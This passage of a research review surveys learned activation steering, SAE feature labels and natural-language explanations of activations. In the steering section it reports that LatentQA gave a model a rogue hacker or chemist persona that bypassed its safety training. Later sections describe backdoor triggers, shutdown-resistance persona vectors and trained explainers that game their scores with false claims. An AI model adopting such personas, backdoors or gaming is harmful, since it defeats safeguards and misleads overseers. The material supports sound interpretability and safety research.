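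Each training example consists of a request, a user prompt x and an answer y that follows both, written by GPT-4o-mini. The quantity to minimise is

L = −log p(y | x, Δ),

which is small when the steered model finds that answer likely. The steered model's own weights stay fixed. The gradient passes back through it into the hypernetwork, which learns to write vectors that make such answers more probable. ReFT-r1 learns in a similar way, but it needs a separate training run for every concept. HyperSteer learns from about 16,000 AxBench concepts at once and can then write a vector for a request it has never seen.

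Sun and colleagues tried three variants. The first takes only the request as input, so it always gives the same vector for the same request. The second also takes the text of the user's prompt. The third uses cross-attention over the steered model's activations on that prompt. The table gives their AxBench scores. "Seen" means the request was in the training data but the user prompts were new.

| Method | 2B, seen | 2B, unseen | 9B, seen | 9B, unseen |
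|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, request only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, with prompt text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, with activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

On the smaller model, the request-only variant does no better than ReFT-r1 on requests from its training data. Both use one vector per concept, so nearly all of HyperSteer's advantage there comes from fitting the vector to the user's prompt. On the larger model, even the request-only variant outperforms ReFT-r1.

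HyperSteer performs on par with prompting only on requests from its training data, although Sun and colleagues make the claim more generally. On unseen requests it trails prompting by about 0.155 on both models, but still beats ReFT-r1 vectors trained for the concepts being tested. The unseen requests, like the training requests, come from labels for SAE features, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". It is therefore unclear how well HyperSteer would handle a different kind of request, such as one to stop flattering the user.

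The largest version of HyperSteer for Gemma-2-2B has about as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B itself. According to a curve that Sun and colleagues fitted, HyperSteer needs about 1,560 trillion arithmetic operations per request when it trains on ten requests, and the figure falls towards 88 trillion as the number of requests grows. Training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion operations, so HyperSteer needs less compute per request once it trains on more than roughly 280 requests.

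### Several steps instead of one vector

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, question the idea that a request should become a single vector. Their model, FLAS, moves the activation in three steps and recalculates the direction after each one:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/3) · v(h_k, t_k, c).

Here c is the written concept, t_k is how far along the path the activation is, and T sets the strength. The network v also gives each token its own direction. It is trained on example answers, as HyperSteer is, with a penalty when different concepts produce similar directions. It has less than 1/26 as many trainable parameters as HyperSteer.

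On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.091. The 9B result looks more like a tie, although Jin and colleagues call FLAS the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. They tested 100 concepts, which gave a margin of error of about 0.05 on the smaller model, and they took the prompting scores from earlier work that used a different set of concepts. Moving to the larger model raised the prompting score by 0.33 but the FLAS score by only 0.10, so the advantage may disappear in models that follow instructions well.

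In an ablation with only one step, FLAS still scored 0.837 on the smaller model, so the extra steps account for only part of its lead over prompting. The score fell to 0.109 when the network had no access to the written concept. The changes FLAS made at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, so no single direction stands for the concept, which makes FLAS harder to inspect than a steering vector.

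### Gradients through a reader

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026, revised from a version first posted in 2024) takes a model that reads activations and uses it to change them. The reader is a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that receives activations from the original's layer 15 in place of words. For example, when the original is given "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", the reader learns to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate". In some examples the researchers hide the activations at the pirate instruction, so the reader has to infer the instruction from its effects on the activations at later tokens.

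To change the model's behaviour, they choose a question q and the answer a that they would like the reader to give. For an activation h, they compute

L = −log p(a | h, q)

and find the gradient of L with respect to h, which shows how to change the activation so that the reader becomes more likely to give that answer. They could apply this change to the activation directly. Instead, they carry the gradient back into small LoRA additions to the model's weights, because this makes the model much cheaper to run afterwards. Their control experiments are therefore a kind of fine-tuning in which the reader supplies the training signal.

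The desired answers come from a prompt. In the debiasing experiment, the researchers instruct the model to avoid stereotypes and have the reader answer 15 fixed questions about the assistant's persona. They then remove that prompt and train the model on ordinary instructions to produce activations for which the reader gives the same answers, which in effect builds the prompt into the weights.

Bias was measured with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" in place of "trailer parks". An unbiased model would assign both sentences the same likelihood, so the ideal gap in log-likelihood is 0, and the model should ideally give the stereotype the higher likelihood in 50% of pairs. The baselines include RepE, which builds steering directions from contrasting prompts and in this case trains their effect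 into the model's weights, and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one text over another.

| Method | Gap, Llama-3-8B | Stereotype preferred, Llama-3-8B | Gap, Gemma-3-4B | Stereotype preferred, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.05 | 64.3% | 5.59 | 57.3% |
| Prompting | 3.95 | 67.9% | 8.44 | 50.8% |
| RepE | 4.38 | 61.5% | 7.88 | 56.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 | 64.5% | 5.28 | 58.3% |
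| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7% | 5.57 | 51.2% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 | 60.9% | 5.07 | 47.6% |

On Llama, LatentQA was the only method with a statistically significant improvement on both measures. Its gap was only 0.12 smaller than DPO's, though, and each gap has an error of 0.09. On Gemma, LatentQA had the smallest gap, but prompting and DPO came closer to 50%. Its main advantage is that it needed no sequences labelled for bias, while DPO and supervised fine-tuning learned from about 2,000.

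The sentiment experiment was less favourable to LatentQA. Pan and colleagues gave the model openings that usually lead to negative text and tried to steer it towards positive continuations, then did the reverse. A classifier scored the continuations from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). When the aim was positive text, RepE scored 3.19, LatentQA 2.83 and prompting 2.80. When the aim was negative text, LatentQA did best with 2.41, followed by RepE with 2.52 and prompting with 2.69. LatentQA's text was also the most varied in both directions. A fourth method, DExperts, scored 2.43 when aiming for positive text and 3.32 when aiming for negative. These scores are clearly the wrong way round, so the two rows may have been swapped. If so, DExperts would have the best positive score and nearly tie for the best negative one.

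Later work, including *Activation Oracles*, has mostly developed LatentQA as a way to read activations. The original researchers repeated the work on Gemma themselves, and the published comparisons of HyperSteer and FLAS do not include LatentQA.

### What each model learns to produce

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues name HyperSteer as the closest precedent for the NLA reconstructor, since both turn text into a vector in activation space, though they learn from different things. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. Its model learns to turn random noise into activations like those found when a text fits a description such as "Be helpful". To steer, it moves an activation partway back towards noise under one description and then forward again under another.

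| Model | Text it receives | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer and FLAS | A request | Making an answer that follows the request more likely |
| LatentQA's reader | A question about an activation | Giving the right answer |
| UniSteer | A description of a behaviour or concept | Producing realistic activations for that description |
| NLA reconstructor | An explanation of one activation | Rebuilding that activation |

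An NLA reconstructor is penalized for the size of its errors, regardless of how they affect the output. If the part of an activation that determines whether a model flatters its user makes up 1% of the variance, a reconstructor could leave it out and lose only 0.01 of its FVE. HyperSteer cannot leave it out, because the model would remain unlikely to produce the training answers. But HyperSteer can use any vector that works, including one unlike anything the model produces by itself, so its success is weak evidence about how the model represents a concept, which an NLA edit is supposed to test.

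In LatentQA, training could push the model into states that the reader describes as unbiased but that have little to do with bias, since the reader was not trained on such states. The CrowS-Pairs results suggest that training had at least some effect on bias itself, because they measure the model's own probabilities and not the reader's answers.

Learning by reconstruction can work for steering. Sun and colleagues trained one request-only HyperSteer to copy existing ReFT-r1 vectors and another to make the right answers likely. In a small test on ten concepts, the copying version scored 0.511 on seen requests and 0.375 on unseen ones, while the other scored 0.517 and 0.340. Copying worked about as well, presumably because the ReFT-r1 vectors were already good at steering, so what a network learns to reconstruct may matter more than whether it learns by reconstruction.

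This makes one proposal by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues more plausible. They suggest training reconstructors to produce steering vectors and probes from descriptions. The HyperSteer experiment is already a small version of this for steering vectors, and UniSteer comes close to it for probes. To decide whether a text is toxic, UniSteer takes the model's activation, partly turns it into noise, rebuilds it under each of two written labels, and picks the label with the smaller error. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements, was 80% to 85% across three models, which matched or beat the trained baselines. UniSteer also beat LoReFT at steering towards ten AxBench concepts on two of the three models, but Shi and colleagues report no prompting baseline for that test. Neither UniSteer nor FLAS starts from an NLA.

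### What a prompt cannot already do

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, retrained HyperSteer and FLAS on 500 concepts and compared them with two kinds of prompt. One was an instruction that a language model wrote for each concept, and the other was a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B on 50 concepts. The first three columns of numbers are for English and use the AxBench scale of 0 to 2.

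| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain, English | Overall gain, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.35 |

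HyperSteer expresses the concept more strongly than the written prompt, but its answers drift much further from the question. The fixed prompt's answers drift nearly as far and express the concept more strongly than HyperSteer's. Rewording a prompt therefore seems to be a crude way of adjusting strength, and adjustable strength is supposed to be an advantage of steering. HyperSteer and FLAS also lose more of their effect when the user writes in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

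Yang and colleagues then combined eleven measures of side effects, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and social bias. None of the activation steering methods they tried expressed concepts more strongly than the written prompt without worse side effects overall. The test may be unfair to FLAS, which in Jin and colleagues' experiments outperformed prompting on unseen concepts only after training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The HyperSteer model in Yang and colleagues' test was also small, with four layers.

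HyperSteer has a clear advantage over other trained methods when there are few labelled examples of each concept. With 24 examples per concept, its overall gain on the larger model was 0.71, compared with 0.23 for ReFT-r1. HyperSteer probably needs fewer examples of each concept because it can reuse what it learned from the others. Prompting needs no examples, and it doesn't require training a new network when the underlying model changes.

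Precision is harder to judge, because AxBench scores depend mostly on whether an answer mentions a concept. Shi and colleagues tested prompts with several exact constraints, such as including a given phrase. On Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer raised the rate at which answers satisfied the constraints from 10.4% to 13.1% with ten constraints, but made no difference with five.

The most interesting possible advantage of an internal intervention is that a user might find it harder to override than a prompt. Sun and colleagues motivate HyperSteer partly by pointing to jailbreaks and to instructions that models forget, but they test neither. Yang and colleagues run jailbreak tests, but only to see whether steering towards an unrelated concept makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. None of these studies tests whether a steered model resists an instruction to drop the concept better than a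 prompted model does.

In the nearest result, Pan and colleagues used LatentQA to give Llama-3-8B the persona of a rogue biologist, chemist or hacker. The modified model answered all 30 harmful requests in their test, while the unmodified model, given only the bare requests, answered none. The method overcame the model's safety training, but they did not test whether a prompt asking for the same persona would have worked. The method also changed the model's weights, so ordinary fine-tuning might have done the same.

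## Whether the description of a direction predicts what steering with it does

A researcher who wants a model to flatter people less might look for a feature labelled "flattery" and turn it down. This works only if turning the feature down has the effect the label suggests. HyperSteer and FLAS avoid this problem because nobody has to interpret the vectors they produce. With a labelled feature, or a steering vector described in words, the researcher predicts the effect from the description, and most descriptions are based on evidence about something other than steering.

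### What a label is based on

An SAE label usually summarizes the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that such a label describes the examples and not the feature itself. The standard check on a label has the same limitation, because it tests whether a judge can use the label to predict which new texts will activate the feature, not what steering with the feature does.

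This can go wrong because the encoder detects feature f with w_f, while steering adds the decoder direction d_f, whose effect depends on what the later layers do with it. For a small push, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the approximation

change in word scores ≈ α J(h) d_f,

where α is the steering strength and J(h) is a table of how much each word's score rises for a tiny increase in each entry of the activation h. The encoder direction w_f does not appear in it. J(h) also changes with h, so one feature can have different effects in different contexts, and a large push can take the model beyond the range where the approximation holds.

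A feature's label often predicts what steering with the feature does, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A model presumably represents a concept because later computation uses it, so what activates a direction should be related to what the direction does. But the relation is loose, and some features that detect a word well have almost no useful effect on the output.

Meng and colleagues generate labels from d_f alone. They insert d_f into a Gemma 3 model and train the later layers to produce a label. Their best version agreed with the reference label for 80.5% of test features near the start of the dictionary, and for 52% to 56% of those drawn from the whole dictionary. However, the training and reference labels both come from Neuronpedia, where they summarize activating texts, so the model learns to guess from d_f which texts activate the feature. It will also learn any wrong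 ideas about steering that the training labels give.

### Gender, age and immigration

The best-known examples of misleading labels are in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a follow-up to the Golden Gate Bridge work. Anthropic turned 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down and measured the effect on the model's stated views on abortion and immigration and on its answers to BBQ, a multiple-choice test of nine kinds of social bias. The table shows some of the changes as steering strength rose between −5 and 5, a range in which the model's general knowledge stayed mostly intact.

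| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| A feature specific to immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |

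The two abortion results match what the labels suggest, but the immigration results do not. On immigration, the pro-life feature had over five times the effect of the immigration feature, although it did not appear to be active in texts about immigration. This is possibly because people's views on the two subjects are correlated in the training data, so the direction represents conservative politics in general even if its strongest examples are all about abortion.

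The label "Gender bias awareness" has a different weakness, because it could describe a feature that makes the model avoid stereotypes or one that makes it express them. The texts that activate the feature fit both readings. Anthropic notes that its automated labels capture a feature's topic but not necessarily how it will change the model's behavior.

These results cover 29 features out of millions and rest on ten sampled answers per question, so the smaller differences may be noise. Other methods also have off-target effects. In a small preliminary test, Anthropic found that prompts were about as imprecise on the same political questions. *SteeringSafety* (2025) uses "entanglement" for cases where changing one safety behaviour affects others, and gives examples from fine-tuning. Features pose a particular problem because their labels lead people to predict specific effects.

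Steering with the feature "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17%, but the score alone doesn't show whether the feature reduced bias in the way its label suggests. That requires checking which answers changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, which compares steering against stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models, reports that steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models, and that aggregate metrics masked this.

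### Interpretable dictionaries and steering

We can't tell from a handful of failures whether good labels help on average. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three small models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on steering, using AxBench, and on interpretability, measured by how often a judge given the labels correctly predicts whether a text activates a feature. They then calculated Kendall's coefficient, the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable one steers better minus the share in which it steers worse.

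The coefficient was 0.298 over 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Interpretability therefore helps somewhat to predict steering, but part of the correlation may come from sparsity, which could affect both scores. Among SAEs of equal sparsity, the average coefficient was only 0.17, with a margin of error that includes zero. The study also compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the better-labelled features within one dictionary steer better than the rest.

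Wang and colleagues also argue that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the features that steer best. They selected features by how much each one changes the model's next-word predictions, and got a coefficient of −0.069. But this coefficient relates an SAE's interpretability to the percentage by which selection improved its steering score, not to the improved score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. The result shows that more interpretable SAEs don't benefit more from selection, not that interpretability stops mattering after it.

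### One feature at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that researchers usually test a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. They argue for a grid of tests that varies the strength and compares single features with groups of features and with random directions. These tests may show that a label describes when a feature is active rather than what the feature causes.

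Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activate it most tend to open with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They asked the model eight questions about its nature, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each question at five steering strengths. For scale, activations at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,600.

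| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If a feature caused disclaimers, turning it up should not make them rarer. At a steering strength of 500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with sentences such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". But only 12 of the 96 answers kept a varied vocabulary and avoided repeating a five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

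A similarly labelled feature in Gemma-2-2B gave much more fluent results. When the researchers turned it down to −200, the model wrote as a collective "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, and 89% of the answers passed the same check for repetition and vocabulary. But the share with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as the label would predict for a suppressed feature. The label failed only to mention the "we", and few labels would describe what a model does when a feature is suppressed. So the sharp contradiction occurs in mostly broken text, and the fluent example is a milder failure. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other convincing case, but it could hardly have found one because Qwen's writing deteriorates even at moderate steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore give no estimate of how common such features are.

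A standard detector of degenerate text, which checks for very short answers and words repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the Qwen answers at 500. Experimenters who rely on such a detector without also checking coherence may record broken text as successful steering.

Accurate labels for single features may also not be enough to predict what happens when several change together. The researchers suppressed three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. At −500, suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they suppressed all three, the recipe sometimes kept its layout but had meaningless codes instead of content, as in "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 answers across all the prompts. It happened in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions that distorted the activations equally, and in none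 of 360 with five other sets of three features. The effect therefore depended on the particular directions, and a reader would not have guessed from the three labels that suppressing them together could damage a recipe.

Suppressing several features together may have an effect of its own, but this is less certain. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features damaged 20.8% of answers to ordinary requests, while suppressing one of them with the same total force damaged 12.5%. With so few answers in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

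### Forecasting side effects without labels

Duan asks whether simple statistics about a feature can forecast how cleanly it will steer. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan adds d_f once, at the last token of a text, and records how the scores of all possible next words change. If Δ_i is the change in text i and Δ̄ is the average change, the stability of the feature is

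average over i of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|,

which is 1 if the push always moves the predictions along the same line. Duan also counts how many features in a later layer change noticeably, and divides by the size of the effect on the predictions to get a measure of collateral change.

The forecasts use information available before steering, such as how close d_f lies to other feature directions, which features tend to be active together, and how strongly d_f directly promotes words. They were moderately accurate, with rank correlations between predicted and actual values of 0.40 to 0.59 for a version of stability that also counts reversals, and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features disturbed. Both measures were hardest to predict for Gemma.

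Duan then used the forecasts to choose features and tested those features on new texts. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less collateral change than those predicted to be messy (0.209 against 0.281), but they were no more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable, with no clear difference in collateral change. In GPT-2, they did better on both measures. The most useful statistic differed from model to model, so anyone making such a forecast has to refit it for each model and SAE.

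This kind of forecast predicts how much collateral change steering will cause but not what its main effect will be, so it could supplement a label but not replace one. The pushes tested were also small, and when Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral change shrank.

The stability scores may be the most important result for anyone who relies on labels. Even for features predicted to be clean, the scores averaged only 0.22 in Llama and 0.17 in Gemma, compared with 0.88 in the tiny Pythia model. In the two larger models, the same small push mostly had different effects on the predictions in different texts, so no short label could describe them accurately. Stronger steering at every token may be more consistent, but this study did not test it.

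Researchers can also measure the effects of steering instead of predicting them. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, add a steering vector and use an SAE to see which features change. They then build vectors that raise a chosen feature and disturb the others as little as possible, and report a better balance of steering and coherence than with difference-of-means vectors or single features. Labels based on activating texts are better suited to this method than to prediction, because the SAE only has to detect what the steered model is doing.

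### Breaking a steering vector into features

Interpreting a steering vector by passing it through an SAE and reading the labels can mislead, for reasons Mayne, Yang and Mahdi explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used 340 pairs of prompts to build a difference-of-means vector for Gemma 2 2B that represents corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction.

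One problem with using an SAE to interpret a steering vector is that the SAE is trained on whole activations, while the vector is a difference between average activations. The vector is much shorter than an activation, so the encoder's fixed offsets b_f outweigh its contribution to the feature scores. The corrigibility vector scored 95.04 on its strongest feature and 36.34 on the next, and a vector of zeros scored 89.06 and 35.94 on the same two features. Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this, because the offsets compensate for components that activations contain whatever the text, and subtracting one average from the other cancels those components out.

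The other problem is that SAE scores cannot be negative. A steering vector often works partly by reducing features, and Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active on their prompts were more active on the negative examples. The SAE gives such features a score of zero. Worse, it may represent their effect with an unrelated feature that points roughly the opposite way.

A small example shows how. Let feature A have the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (−0.8, 0.6), so that their cosine similarity is −0.8. Suppose A detects resistance to correction and B detects something irrelevant, such as cookery. A scores 3 on average on the negative examples and 1 on the positive ones, while B is inactive on both. The steering vector is then (1 − 3) × (1, 0) = (−2, 0), and a correct reading is "less resistance to correction". If the encoder uses the same two directions with no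 offsets, the scores for this vector are

A: ReLU(1 × (−2) + 0 × 0) = ReLU(−2) = 0

B: ReLU(−0.8 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0) = ReLU(1.6) = 1.6.

The SAE's description of the vector is thus "more cookery". Its reconstruction is 1.6 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1.28, 0.96), which is weaker than the original along A and has a component that the original lacked. In the real SAE, features 14004 and 3517 have a cosine similarity of −0.82 and behave this way.

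Mayne and colleagues suggest passing the positive and negative activations through the SAE separately, then subtracting the scores. In the example, this correctly gives −2 for A and 0 for B. Each input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, but the result includes the SAE's errors from both passes. Even a correct list of features consists of labels, which have the weaknesses described above.

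### Naming a vector in words

Text readers seem to cope better with steering vectors. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a model to write example texts, or exemplars, that strongly activate a given direction. The reward for a text x and a direction v is

s(v, x) = the largest value of cos(v, h_t) over the tokens t of x,

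where h_t is the activation at token t when the original model reads x. An NLA's verbalizer gets its reward from a reconstructor, which is itself a trained model that the verbalizer might learn to exploit. This reward comes directly from the model under study, so anyone can check an exemplar by running that model on it.

The researchers compared the exemplar generator with three other methods on Qwen3.6-27B: an NLA for the same model that reaches an FVE of about 0.75; the J-lens, which turns a direction into a ranked list of words; and a search of 10 million tokens for the passages that best match the vector. They used difference-of-means vectors for 334 AxBench concepts and 119 persona vectors, which they trained to make the model favour statements that fit a trait such as narcissism or resistance to being shut down. The generator had not seen steering vectors in training. For each vector,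 the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts from one method and picked the concept from ten candidates.

| What the judge read | AxBench vectors | Persona vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Generated exemplars | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA explanations | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Summary of J-lens words | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Passages from corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New labelled examples | 99.4% | 99.2% |

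The differences between the exemplars and the NLA are within chance, and both clearly beat the J-lens and corpus search. The exemplars are about a quarter as long as the NLA's explanations. Results were much lower for AxBench concepts from code and mathematics. On mathematics, the NLA scored 50%, but the judge did no better with new labelled examples, so that part of the test provides little evidence about the readers.

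Most SAE labels also start from corpus search. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that, despite its poor results elsewhere, corpus search produced better labels than generated exemplars did. Labels based on corpus passages covered 71% of the new texts that activated a feature, compared with 38% for labels based on generated exemplars, because the exemplars for a feature resemble each other too closely.

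All of these tests measure how well a reader names an existing vector, not whether it can produce a new one from a concept. An NLA could name every vector correctly and still have a reconstructor that turns edited text into vectors that steer the model weakly or in the wrong direction.

Choosing from ten candidates is also much easier than interpreting a vector from scratch. One persona vector represented the wish to remove safety precautions in order to be more helpful. A typical NLA text about it described an encyclopedia article on numerology and optimization theory, with arguments about maximizing human happiness and freedom. The judge identified the persona correctly every time, but a researcher without the list of candidates would probably not have guessed it. For the same vector, the J-lens produced words including "freedom" and "restrictions". The judge then got the topic right but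 chose the opposite trait, support for oversight, and the same kind of error occurred with "gender bias awareness".

A description counts as correct in this test if it names the concept in the examples that the researchers used to build the vector, but the vector may do something else. The NLA named 92.8% of the AxBench concepts, while the judge could recognize only 85.6% of the concepts in the steered model's output. For at least 24 of the 334 vectors, then, the NLA named a concept that the judge could not find in the output. Doubling the steering strength reduces that minimum to 13. The two percentages are nearly equal for persona vectors, perhaps because the researchers trained those vectors for their effect on the model's preferences. In a separate case, an activation oracle for Gemma 2 9B gave the same description to two vectors, only one of which changed the model's behaviour.

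De Schamphelaere and colleagues come closest to testing a forecast in an experiment on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. They trained 48 small additions to the model, each of which makes it produce certain words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". Each addition writes a single direction into the residual stream, so the right description of that direction is its effect. From the direction alone, the exemplar generator produced at least one of the hidden words in 85% of samples for the 32 backdoors with ordinary trigger words, which corpus search rarely did. The rate was 21% for the 16 backdoors triggered by three-digit codes. The researchers scored each direction with whichever sign gave the better match, which requires already knowing the hidden words.

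## Whether a text explanation has to be true to reconstruct an activation

When researchers tested how well NLAs name steering vectors, they knew which concept each vector came from. With an ordinary activation, they have no known answer to check the explanation against. NLA training doesn't provide one either, because it scores an explanation only by how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

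### Identifying a state without explaining it

Their example is an explanation that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can roughly locate the activation from the vocabulary, and may need nothing else. If someone deleted the remark about bad news, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the edit moved the reconstructed vector. Intervening on the state could distinguish these versions, because each implies a different effect on the model's behavior.

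Words about a state's purpose can still affect the reconstruction. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" moved the reconstruction far enough to alter a poem. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that a word's score depends on where it moves the vector, and a false word can move the vector to the right place.

The score can also ignore a true and useful statement. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show this with an activation h that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). If the reconstruction u also has length 1, the squared error is

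‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2h · u.

Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. The average error is 2 − 2μ · u. It is smallest when u points along μ, where it equals 2 − 2‖μ‖. With no explanation, μ is (0, 0) and the error is 2. Now suppose the explanation is "the activation is horizontal", and this is true. Only (1, 0) and (−1, 0) fit it. Their average is also (0, 0), so the error is still 2, even though the explanation rules out half the possibilities.

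Reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee truth, but the two could still go together in practice. That depends on what the reconstructor has learned to use.

### Rewriting, deleting and reversing claims

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a code unrelated to the ordinary meaning of the words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. It fell much further when they condensed an explanation to two or three sentences or removed its contradictions, but these changes also remove information. The results are good evidence that the reconstructor relies on meaning rather than exact wording, but they provide no evidence that the explanations are true, because a false claim remains false when it is paraphrased or translated.

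Deleting claims is a more direct test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge compare each claim in the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations with the input text, and measured how much the reconstruction error rose when they removed that claim. Removing true claims raised the error more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text raised it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

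Šekrst and Geld take the same data as evidence that the score measures closeness to the subject rather than truth. It gives partial credit to false claims that come close, and a measure of truth would give them none. They also note that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about what the model was doing with that text.

Repetition across tokens is a more practical sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several of these tokens were more often true. This makes sense if the verbalizer reads the theme from each activation but invents new details each time. Checking for repetition wouldn't catch an error that the verbalizer makes consistently.

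In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced one specific claim in an explanation of a Qwen2.5-7B activation with a false alternative, left the rest unchanged and measured how much the reconstruction changed. Only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic in only 28% of the cases where the activation did contain it. Even so, the reconstruction remained good when Dingeto paraphrased the explanation and became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. This suggests that the reconstruction depends on the general subject and very little on particular facts.

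This fits the deletion results. Deleting a claim about a Korean king removes a hint that the text concerns Korean history, whereas changing the king's name keeps the hint. Many of the details may not be in the activation. A linear probe was about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as it was at recovering the general subject.

Dingeto also found a kind of code that paraphrasing would probably miss. In small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known, all five standard training runs produced false claims that the reconstructor relied on. For instance, a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together might consistently use "mirror" for some other object, and a faithful paraphrase would still mention a mirror. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of false claims that mattered to the reconstruction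 fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to matter. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is therefore a better test for this problem than paraphrasing.

The score is also easy to game. On Pythia-160M, a very small model, Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction. This removed about 87% of the penalty for using a false word. As a remedy, Dingeto trains the model itself to keep chosen content easy for a probe to read, then checks the explanation against the probe. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. This method covers only content chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model under study.

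### How many claims are false

The Opus 4.6 NLA is right about themes more often than about particulars. The judge found support in the text for 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people, places or works, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a real chronicle that does not appear in the text.

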